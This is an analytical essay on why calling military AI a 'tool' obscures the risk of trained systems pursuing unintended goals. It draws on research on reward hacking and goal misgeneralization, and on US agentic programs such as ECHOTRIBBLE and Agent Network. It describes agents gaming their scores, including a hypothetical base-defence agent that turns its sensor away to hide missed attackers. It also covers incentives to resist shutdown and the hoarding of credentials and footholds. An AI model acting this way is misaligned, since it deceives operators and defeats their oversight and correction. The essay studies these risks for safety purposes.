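# How treating military AI as a tool can hide the risk that it pursues the wrong goals

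## What does it mean to call military AI a tool?

The tool framing of military AI describes an AI system as an instrument whose user sets its objective. On this view, the only risks are that the system malfunctions or that someone misuses it. Armed forces and their suppliers usually talk about AI this way, and for most of the history of military computing the description was accurate. A guided missile, for example, homes in on the target its crew assigns. It may miss, or the crew may assign the wrong building, but nobody needs to check whether the missile is pursuing a different goal from the one it was given.

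Armed forces are adopting agentic systems, which plan how to reach a goal and carry out the plan over many steps, using software or hardware, with little supervision. Developers train these systems, and training can leave a system with a different objective from the one people intended. This gap is goal divergence, which many sources call misalignment. Some analysts worry that the word "tool" leads defence institutions to overlook it. Whether the analysts are right depends first on what people mean by the word.

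### Tool, coach and enforcer

In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) define a system as a tool when its remit is narrow and its goal is well specified. They treat the tool as a dominant way of understanding AI. They compare such a system to a hammer, and their military examples include target-recognition algorithms and missile defence.

To find where the word "tool" stops applying, Probasco and Jang imagine a drone above My Lai, the Vietnamese village where US soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people in March 1968. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed several times to interrupt the massacre and confronted the lieutenant in command. A drone that only relayed video would be a tool, but one that urged the lieutenant to stop would be weighing one aim of the operation (destroy the enemy, protect the unit) against another (spare civilians) and recommending which should come first. Probasco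 and Jang call this arbitrating among goals, and a system with the discretion to do it is a coach. The goals may be "global", guiding a whole operation, or "local", such as holding fire for a minute to reassess. They also give the example of an alarm clock, which is a tool even though it frustrates the sleeper's wish to keep sleeping. It would no longer be a tool if it recommended a new job with a later start.

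Unlike a tool, a coach has discretion over goals. It becomes an enforcer when people can no longer ignore it, as with a drone that threatens to shoot. Probasco and Jang stress that the freedom to ignore a system comes in degrees, so a drone that reports the lieutenant to headquarters falls somewhere between a coach and an enforcer.

Commanders and engineers grant or withhold both discretion and freedom to override. The imaginary drone protects civilians because somebody wanted it to. The scale has no place for a system that arbitrates among goals without permission, or one that is given a narrow remit but pursues a different goal within it. That is hardly a fault in an article about command and ethics, but it means that "tool", in this sense, describes what people have authorised and can't be used to predict what a trained system will do.

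### Machines predict, people judge

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give a more scholarly version of the same idea, based on economics, in *Prediction and Judgment*. In a passage reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, they call modern AI a "better, faster, and cheaper form of statistical prediction". According to Georgia Tech's summary of the article, a decision has four parts: data about the situation, a prediction drawn from the data, a judgment about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action. When one ingredient of a product gets cheaper, the ingredients used with it become more valuable. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper, so good data and clear judgment have become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that either is reliably available in war, and they expect reliance on AI to bring militaries friction and controversy.

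A small calculation shows how they divide the work between machine and people. Suppose an air-defence classifier estimates that a radar contact is hostile with probability *p*. Let *L* be the harm of letting a hostile contact through and *C* the harm of shooting down a harmless one. Firing is the better choice when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If shooting down an airliner is ten times as bad as letting a hostile contact through, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The machine supplies *p*, while people supply *C* and *L*, which express their aims as numbers and can't be worked out from radar data.

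This seems right for a classifier, but it is less convincing for a system that takes hundreds of steps between one human instruction and the next. Many of those steps involve a small trade-off, such as whether saving an hour is worth setting off an alarm, and the system settles it according to whatever priorities it learned in training. The system is then making judgments that nobody decided to delegate to it. An essay on the nuclear-policy site of CSIS, a Washington think tank, raises the related objection that as commanders come to depend on machine analysis, it will become harder to separate the machine's prediction from the human's judgment.

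### Intended, specified and learned objectives

Suppose a system routes supply convoys. The commander wants the trucks to arrive with nobody hurt and, if asked, would add that they must avoid the crowded market street. The intended objective is what the commander or developer wants achieved, including the limits they would insist on if asked. The developer then writes a score, such as one point for each truck that arrives and minus fifty for each truck lost. This score is the specified objective, and it leaves out the rule about the market street.

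Next the developer trains the system on records from a region where patrols covered every road and reported every attack. In those records, a road without attack reports is a safe road, so a system that looks for safety and one that looks for an absence of reports would choose the same routes and earn the same score. The army then moves the software to a province where patrols avoid the most dangerous valleys and so file no reports from them. The system may send the convoy through one of those valleys. If it does, its learned objective, meaning the goal that best predicts its behavior, including in situations it was not trained on, was to find roads without attack reports. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and they distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system earns its score in a way the designers did not intend.

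None of these distinctions matters for a hammer, because a hammer has no objective apart from its user's. An analyst who calls the routing system a tool makes the same assumption about it. The analyst takes "the system's objective" to mean what the user told it to do, and assumes that this is what the user wants. When something goes wrong, the analyst can then explain it only as malfunction or misuse.

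Neither malfunction nor misuse describes the convoy in the valley well. The software read the map correctly and would have planned a competent detour if it had met a blown bridge. Nobody misused it either. Calling any result the user dislikes a malfunction hides a practical difference. Breakdowns degrade performance, and engineers reduce them by making the machine better at its task. A system with a divergent goal remains fully competent, and making it more capable helps it pursue that goal more effectively.

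### How a system can have an objective that nobody wrote

Traditional software cannot surprise its makers in quite this way, because it consists of instructions that people wrote. Many homing missiles, for example, steer by a rule called proportional navigation. The missile's sideways acceleration equals a constant, typically between three and five, multiplied by the closing speed and by the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates. An engineer can find that rule in the code, explain it and change it. A trained neural network has no such written rule. It starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer runs examples through it, measures the error, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Rickli and Knappe (2026) note in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that such systems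 learn statistical patterns from data and do not follow explicit rules. The developer chooses the examples and the measure of error but not the weights themselves, and it remains difficult to work out from the weights what the system will pursue.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The system acts, a program or a person returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The algorithm tries to maximise the expected total reward over a whole run of steps, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ, often with later rewards counting for somewhat less. An action that lowers the reward now can therefore be worthwhile if it leads to more reward later, which is why the method suits tasks that require planning. The system ordinarily receives rewards only during training. A missile's computer applies its guidance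 rule on every flight, whereas a fielded network acts on the habits that past rewards left in its weights. The reward is part of the specified objective, and the learned objective is whatever those habits add up to.

A system can be more or less agentic. Rickli and Knappe list four factors that make it more so: the complexity of its surroundings, the complexity of its goal, its independence in carrying out that goal, and its adaptability. Current systems are usually built around a large language model, which receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into subtasks, and runs a search, a script or a network command. It then reads the result, revises the plan, stores notes for later and continues. Rickli and Knappe describe this as a shift from a passive, supportive tool to an active executor. Yet they still class agentic AI as "human-agency AI", reasoning that people define the broad goals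 and the system only extends their reach.

The most defensible reason to keep calling an agent a tool is probably that a person delegates a goal and the system fills in the detail. But this establishes only where the goal came from, not whether the system is following it. The system produces the subtasks whether or not it is following that goal.

Commercial labels are not much help in deciding whether a system is still a tool. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* compares how leading firms define an AI agent and finds that autonomy is the only feature they all require, though they disagree about what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey appears to include them. A vendor can therefore sell a simple script as an agent, or market a powerful system as an assistant and avoid scrutiny. Whether "tool" still fits has to be judged by what each system does.

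### What the US military is fielding and seeking

The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a portal that the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War) opened in December 2025 to give its staff access to commercial AI models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official as saying that, by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. Officials' figures vary, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher number of users.

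Staff can also build agents on the portal by describing what they want in plain language. They made more than 103,000 in under five weeks and ran them 1.1 million times, or about eleven times per agent, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Google, whose software they use, has since put the total at more than half a million in *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an article it sponsored in Defense One. The Department of War's announcement, *Launch of Agent Designer*, calls the agents "custom AI assistants" and invites staff to "build the tools" they need.

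It is fair to call most of these agents tools. The popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates on unclassified networks. Their task is narrow, their goal is clear, and a person should review each draft before anyone uses it. But it is hard to know whether this is true of every agent. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reported in June 2026 that a defence intelligence security official conceded that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

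That article's main subject, a targeting aid called Agent Network, is a harder case. It can be compared with the Maven Smart System, an earlier targeting program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's computer-vision models find potential targets in live video and mark each with a yellow box. The user can then select a target and compare the weapons available to strike it. This is target recognition, which Probasco and Jang give as an example of a tool.

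Agent Network has a wider job. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if that is true, Agent Network looks more like a coach than a tool. Probasco and Jang name decision-support systems for commanders as an emerging kind of coach, and they hold that a system free to recommend a wide range of options is much more than a simple tool. A commander who picks one of five options has no say over the findings that the agents never turned into options. The department's assurance covers who decides to strike, but not what standard the agents apply when they turn one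 finding into an option and pass over another.

Agents on the Army's networks already take actions as well as give advice. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up a small group called Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By August, the command was using 17 agentic and cyber-protection "mission elements" to search the defence network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, insisted then that humans still carried all the risk. In October, he described treating each agent "just like a human operator", which is how one would speak of a subordinate rather than a tool. He added that none of the agents had strayed and that the command meant to reduce their guardrails step by step, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use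 of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Narrow permissions and human checks keep these agents within the definition of a tool for now. However, their clean record comes from a period of tight restrictions, so it is weak evidence of how agents will behave under looser ones.

Project Griffin, another Army effort, would have agents read the service's network sensors and take defensive action automatically. Harper (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, that the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who said in August that the service needed help to implement agents securely, because adversaries who attacked "a bunch of agents roaming around" would leave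 it exposed. This is a fear that an enemy would misuse the agents. How far Griffin fits the definition will depend on what it is permitted to do. An agent that may only block a listed address has a narrow remit, but one that may cut off any part of a network to save the rest has to weigh one goal against another.

ECHOTRIBBLE, also from Army Cyber Command, fits the description of a tool worst. Its agents would move through computer networks and "neutralize" what they find there. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that documents for prospective contractors describe offensive missions as the main focus. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites public records, according to which the software "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. In one example from the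 Army's slides, the software lands on a laptop, discovers the devices nearby and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Companies submitted 65 white papers, five companies presented to an assessment team in October, and the team picked one. In the slides, which date from June, the Army planned a prototype for around 23 November.

These are requirements, not observations of a working system, so they cannot show what any ECHOTRIBBLE agent has learned to pursue, but they do show how much the Army wants to hand over. Even Biddle's critical article describes turning AI agents into "tools of war". They would be tools in the everyday sense of things used against an enemy, but not by Probasco and Jang's test, because the remit covers whatever the agent can reach and the goal leaves large choices open. In the contractors' document, neutralizing a target can include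 "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". An agent would have to choose between those options based on what else its commanders care about, such as staying hidden or sparing a machine that civilians also depend on, and it may have no way to ask them from inside an air-gapped network.

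## How can a trained system come to pursue a different goal?

A trained system can end up with a wrong goal without anyone intending it. In reward hacking, the developer writes a score that fails to capture what people want, and the system learns to score well without doing what they want. In goal misgeneralization, the score is right, but the system can learn a proxy goal because pursuing it looks the same as pursuing the intended goal in every training situation. Researchers do not always keep the terms apart, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking. The distinction is still useful because the developer has to correct the score to fix reward hacking and change the training situations to fix goal misgeneralization.

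### A robot arm that only seemed to grasp

A well-known case of reward hacking came from an attempt to avoid badly written scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short video clips of a system's behavior and picks the one closer to what they want. A program infers the reward function that best explains the person's choices, reinforcement learning trains the system on that reward, and the person then compares new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour.

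Training worked less well for grasping, where one robot placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold the object. The intended objective was a real grip, but the specified objective was the approval of people watching on video, who could not judge depth well enough to see the difference. Each time they preferred a clip of the false grasp, training made that pose more likely. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

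The arm moved just as its training had shaped it to move, without any malfunction or any intent to trick its judges. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a think tank's paper on alignment and national security, points out that the arm had no concept of the true objective, or even of deception.

### An invented example: the base-defence agent

Suppose an agent defends an air base and earns one point each time a hostile track, the symbol for one detected aircraft or drone, leaves the display. The developer chose this score because shooting down an attacker removes its track, and software can count tracks without anyone inspecting wreckage. The agent can launch an interceptor, which succeeds 60 percent of the time, or move its own sensor, which clears the track 95 percent of the time because the sensor no longer covers that part of the sky.

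If the agent has time for only one action per track, launching earns 0.60 points on average and moving the sensor earns 0.95. A weak planner might compare only different ways of launching, in which case it would behave as the commander wants. A better planner predicts the effects of more actions, including how turning the sensor away changes the display, and picks the action with the higher expected score.

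A launch is worth 0.6 of a stopped attacker to the commander. Moving the sensor is worth nothing and probably does harm, because the attacker keeps coming and the people on the base lose their warning.

An agent with time for both actions would score even higher by launching first and then hiding its misses, which earns 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.98 points per track.

| What the agent does | Points per 100 tracks | Attackers stopped | Attackers that get through unseen |
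|---|---|---|---|
| Launches an interceptor | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Moves the sensor | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| Launches, then moves the sensor after a miss | 98 | 60 | 38 |

The last row may be the most worrying, since the agent does shoot attackers down and the display looks almost perfect. Somebody has to notice the loophole before it can be closed, but the fix is then easy. In the one-action case, subtracting more than 0.35 points for each sensor move makes launching the better choice again. An agent with more actions may have more loopholes, such as relabelling a hostile track as friendly.

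Experiments suggest that better optimisers find loopholes that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks. With five of the nine rewards, the agents ended up doing badly by the true objective, and in four of those cases their performance dropped suddenly at some level of capability. In the traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which stranded its passengers but meant that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down.

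The other four rewards did not cause this problem, and in the Atari game more capable agents generally did better by both measures. So greater capability makes a flawed score worse only when it lets an agent exploit a loophole that raises the score. Developers of current models have reason to expect that this will happen often. CNAS notes that a growing share of progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behavior that scores well, including shortcuts.

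### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A perfect score in training would not show that a system had learned the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other rewards, so the score matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, however, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

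The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. To check whether the agent was heading for the wall rather than just going right, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 trials.

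A success rate alone would have hidden much of this. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only ran and jumped to the right got it 55.50 percent of the time. Most of the agent's coins had simply been in its way, and its small advantage may come from being better at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues' own proprietary method, which proposed two candidate goals and let a person choose between them, raised the rate to 71.70 percent.

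An easier remedy is to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent was far more likely to pursue it. But they knew what to vary because they had built the flaw into the training themselves. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. A designer who wanted the agent to seek lines would call that wrong, but training had given the agent no reason to prefer shape to color.

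*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows mathematically why training may not rule out a proxy goal if it rarely conflicts with the true goal. Suppose performance is scored from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behavior in a share *α* of training situations. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average score is at most *α* below the best possible. Real training also stops slightly short of the best possible score, by some amount *ε*. If *α* is no larger than *ε*, training can produce the proxy-seeking agent and still count as a success. For example, if the goals conflict in one situation in 1,000, the agent's average score is at most 0.001 below the best possible.

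The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also study a training method meant to prevent it, in which an adversary keeps choosing the situations where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In theory, this prevents the failure in every situation the simulator can produce, but in their experiments it only made the failure less common. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the situations that would reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is still correct in them. Those requirements are hard to meet when simulating a war. CNAS argues that conflict is unusually likely to produce situations outside a system's training, partly because the enemy is trying to disrupt the system.

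### The same failure in language models

Even a model with broad knowledge of human intentions might make the same mistake as the CoinRun agent, which was a small network that saw only pixels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reported an early sign of this in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They showed Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. They then gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, and it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had picked up the rule of asking at least one question, which fitted all ten examples.

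Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a much closer counterpart to CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems in which the correct answer was always option A, so the models were rewarded only for correct answers. On 135 new problems with shuffled options, the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1-8B, fell from 82 to 31 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The share of problems on which it chose A rose from 26 to 94 percent.

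Some of the models could still do the math. In many cases, the written reasoning reached the right number, but the model chose A anyway. For one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, this happened on about 66 percent of the problems when another language model judged the reasoning, and on 19 percent under a stricter check of the numbers. The habit also appeared outside arithmetic, though the evidence comes from a single moral question. On that question, another small model chose a harmful option 84 percent of the time when it was A, and never when it was B.

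Some larger models resisted the shortcut, so the failure is not inevitable. But even after further training on shuffled problems, several models that recovered on math still favoured A on general-knowledge questions.

Training can also select among behaviors that a model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a model to act as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Rewarding correct answers to A-labelled questions then raised accuracy on them from 40 to 63 percent. Accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now always acted as Alice. The researchers built this failure by hand and say that it may not resemble natural ones, but it shows that a model can succeed in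 training and still completely refuse to do identical work elsewhere.

### When "goal" is a useful description

Always choosing A is barely a goal, and a critic might say the same of running to the right. Shah and colleagues address this by defining goals in terms of behavior. A system's behavior is consistent with a goal if the system performs that task well in the given situation, whether or not it has a desire or any internal representation of the goal. They call a case goal misgeneralization only if the system could also have done the intended task, and otherwise count it as an ordinary failure.

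One example shows the difference between a system that breaks down and one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. An agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary breakdown. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe them. We can predict this behavior well by assuming that the agent is trying to follow its partner, but not by assuming that it is broken.

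Langosco and colleagues propose a way to calculate how likely it is that a system is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable the system's path would be if it were maximising some reward with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed table of responses. If the path is more probable under the reward explanation, they treat the system as pursuing a goal. In a small grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so it is more useful for clarifying the concept than for inspecting real systems.

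In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular colored shapes in mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had not trained on. For each agent, they gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The predictions matched the more frequent choice about 90 percent of the time, although nothing in training had required the agents to be this consistent. Preferences from a first round of training also survived a second round with a different target. If language models behave the same way, a defence ministry that retrains a commercial model may add new goals without fully removing the old ones, but experiments in toy mazes are weak evidence about language models.

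"Goal" is therefore a useful word for a system that acts on its surroundings and adjusts its actions as circumstances change, so that it still reaches the same kind of outcome. Someone who knows that outcome can predict the system's behavior in a new situation better than someone who has only a list of its past responses.

Many military systems don't pursue a learned goal. A fixed image classifier, such as those in Maven, assigns a label to an image. It may have learned to recognise the background instead of the vehicle, which is dangerous, but if an analyst rejects its label, it doesn't try another way to get the label accepted. It should be studied by measuring its error rates on varied images. The same goes for translation software and most programs that sort maintenance requests. A homing missile is a less clear case because it can reach the same target from many directions, but it follows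 a written rule and has no learned objective. A network-defence agent that looks for another route when one is blocked, then carries on, is a much better candidate for having a learned goal.

### Why long tasks matter

Over a long task, an agent's small errors in one direction can add up to more than larger errors in random directions. Suppose each step adds an error of size 1 that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors largely cancel, so the total after *n* steps is typically about √*n*, or 100 after 10,000 steps. If each step instead adds a constant bias of 0.1, the total after 10,000 steps is 1,000. After 100 steps, however, both totals are about 10, so a bias that dominates a long task can be hard to notice in a short one.

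This assumes that the random errors are independent, all errors simply add up, the bias never changes direction and nobody corrects anything along the way. Correction would not necessarily reduce the bias, because an agent that checks its work against its learned objective will catch slips but won't flag a step that serves that objective. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that in long tasks, a small gap between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Scoring each intermediate step might reveal errors sooner, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that scoring would expose a wrong objective.

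The best evidence so far suggests that real agents do not have the steady bias assumed in the illustration above. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into bias squared, the part that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, the part that changes. If the illustration described real agents, variance would make up about 91 percent of the error at 10 steps, 50 percent at 100 and 1 percent at 10,000. Hägele and colleagues ran several language models many times on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, and found instead that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same coding task.

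Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a serious objection to treating every long task as a chance for hidden goals to accumulate. It is not decisive, because the models they studied date from 2025 and bias can still be large even when it makes up a smaller share of the error. Hägele and colleagues also think their result makes research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important.

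Long tasks can also take an agent out of its training conditions, even when no enemy interferes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent for 25 steps at a time to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields available for protection. Monsters were nearly always present during training, so gathering shields was useful. In a 200-step test, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, which put it in a situation it had rarely encountered. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step runs did not have this problem.

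### Access, resources and staying switched on

Some subgoals, such as getting more passwords, computing power or time, can help an agent achieve almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals because the agent pursues them as means and not for their own sake.

Suppose the base-defence agent expects 1,000 tracks, and its operator plans to switch it off after 200. At 0.95 points per track, the agent would lose the 760 points it expects from the other 800. If it had learned to value real interceptions instead, it would still lose 480 points, so either goal gives it a reason to stay on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general claim that an agent has an incentive to avoid human override whatever objective it actually acquired, even if the intended objective was ordinary.

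The argument holds only if the agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences and has an objective that extends past the moment of shutdown. If it cares only about the track in front of it, the other 800 don't matter to it. The agent must also know that a shutdown is coming and have some way to affect it. Its learned objective must not contain anything that weighs heavily against interfering, such as a strong tendency to stay within its permissions.

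The attempt must also be worth the risk. If the operator would switch the agent off at once after a failed attempt, the agent risks the 190 points it would have earned from the first 200 tracks for a chance at 950 from all 1,000. That makes sense only if the chance of success is above 20 percent, so good security can remove the incentive even when the goal is wrong. Hägele and colleagues add that the whole scenario depends on a system that keeps optimising coherently over a long period, and they did not find this in the models they tested.

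A system may not always need foresight to pursue a different goal, because training can make it habitually seek something that was only useful as a means. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce, so most of the work was finding keys. They then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. An agent trained on network tasks where extra access usually helped might similarly gather access it has no use for.

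CNAS worries about a quiet version of this in national security systems, in which a model stores credentials or secures a lasting foothold on other machines to preserve its ability to act later. This would be especially hard to recognise in a cyber agent, because the same acts can be part of its job. The Army's slides for ECHOTRIBBLE, for example, show the software copying itself to nearby devices by design. An observer who saw only the copying could not tell whether the agent was serving its commander's goal or a different one.

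## Why can a system pass reliability tests and still have the wrong goal?

Armed forces normally decide whether to trust a system by measuring how often it fails. This reveals a wrong goal only if pursuing that goal makes the system fail during the test. The CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right would have done well in any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end, and more tests would only have made its developers more confident.

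### What reliability testing measures

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) defines reliability as a system's capability to perform its intended functions. Engineers usually express it as a probability of success or as the mean time between failures. A radar that breaks down four times in 2,000 hours has a mean time between failures of 500 hours. Engineers look for the cause of each failure, change the design and test again. Military users then operate the system under realistic conditions to see whether it is good enough.

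Testers need a written requirement to count failures against, so a reliability figure describes how well a system meets its specified objective, even though "intended functions" may sound as if it covers everything the commander wants. The figure also depends on test conditions, which, as the National Research Council points out, may not match the way troops use the system.

Within those limits, testing catches many problems. FlightGlobal reported that only one of three tests of a new American anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER, succeeded in fiscal 2025, and that other tests slipped while the program dealt with the problems. Good results can also end scrutiny. The US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Pentagon's test office judged that they had guided accurately and worked as intended, then took the bomb off its oversight list, according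 to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. Ending oversight makes sense for a bomb, which works the same way each time, but it would make less sense for an agent that its developer retrains every few months.

Officials have often ignored bad results. Half of the 52 major defence systems that the test office reported on between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all of them went into full-rate production.

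### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, traced the failure to how the computer handled time. After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only that area. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second. Converting the count into a form the computer could use lost less than one part in a million of precision, but the resulting timing error grew the longer the system ran.

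| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the search area in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the computer searched in the wrong place, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and operate for only a few hours at one location. Israeli data revealed the problem two weeks before the attack, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the search area, but did not specify how long. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died.

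In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot missiles killed three allied aircrew. On 22 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators had little information about the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. In a second incident, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18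 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training did not cover it but taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. By one measure, that trust was justified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But two of the 11 engagements by US units were against friendly aircraft.

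Both failures can be explained without a divergent goal. At Dhahran, the system searched for the right kind of target in the wrong place. The loss of the Tornado is a little closer to goal divergence, because the criteria people had written covered aircraft they did not want to shoot down, so the specified objective differed from the intended one. But the computer had not learned an objective of its own through training, and an engineer could find the criteria and narrow them.

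### How a wrong goal differs from unreliability

In their CNAS paper, Withers, Kim and Chiu use the Patriot failures as examples of unreliability and argue that misalignment differs from unreliability in three ways. Greater capability can make misalignment worse, because a system that has learned to target the wrong things will get better at finding them. Testing may not reveal misalignment, because the wrong objective can produce the right behavior until conditions change. Errors from misalignment are also more likely to compound, because the system keeps working towards the wrong objective and may counteract attempts to correct it. All three claims are plausible, but each has counterexamples.

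The claim about capability is most convincing when nothing else changes, but developers usually change the training as well. CNAS itself notes that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 were especially prone to reward hacking, and that both companies then released more capable models that misbehaved less. In the system card released with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic likewise reports that the model is less aligned than the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. But when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

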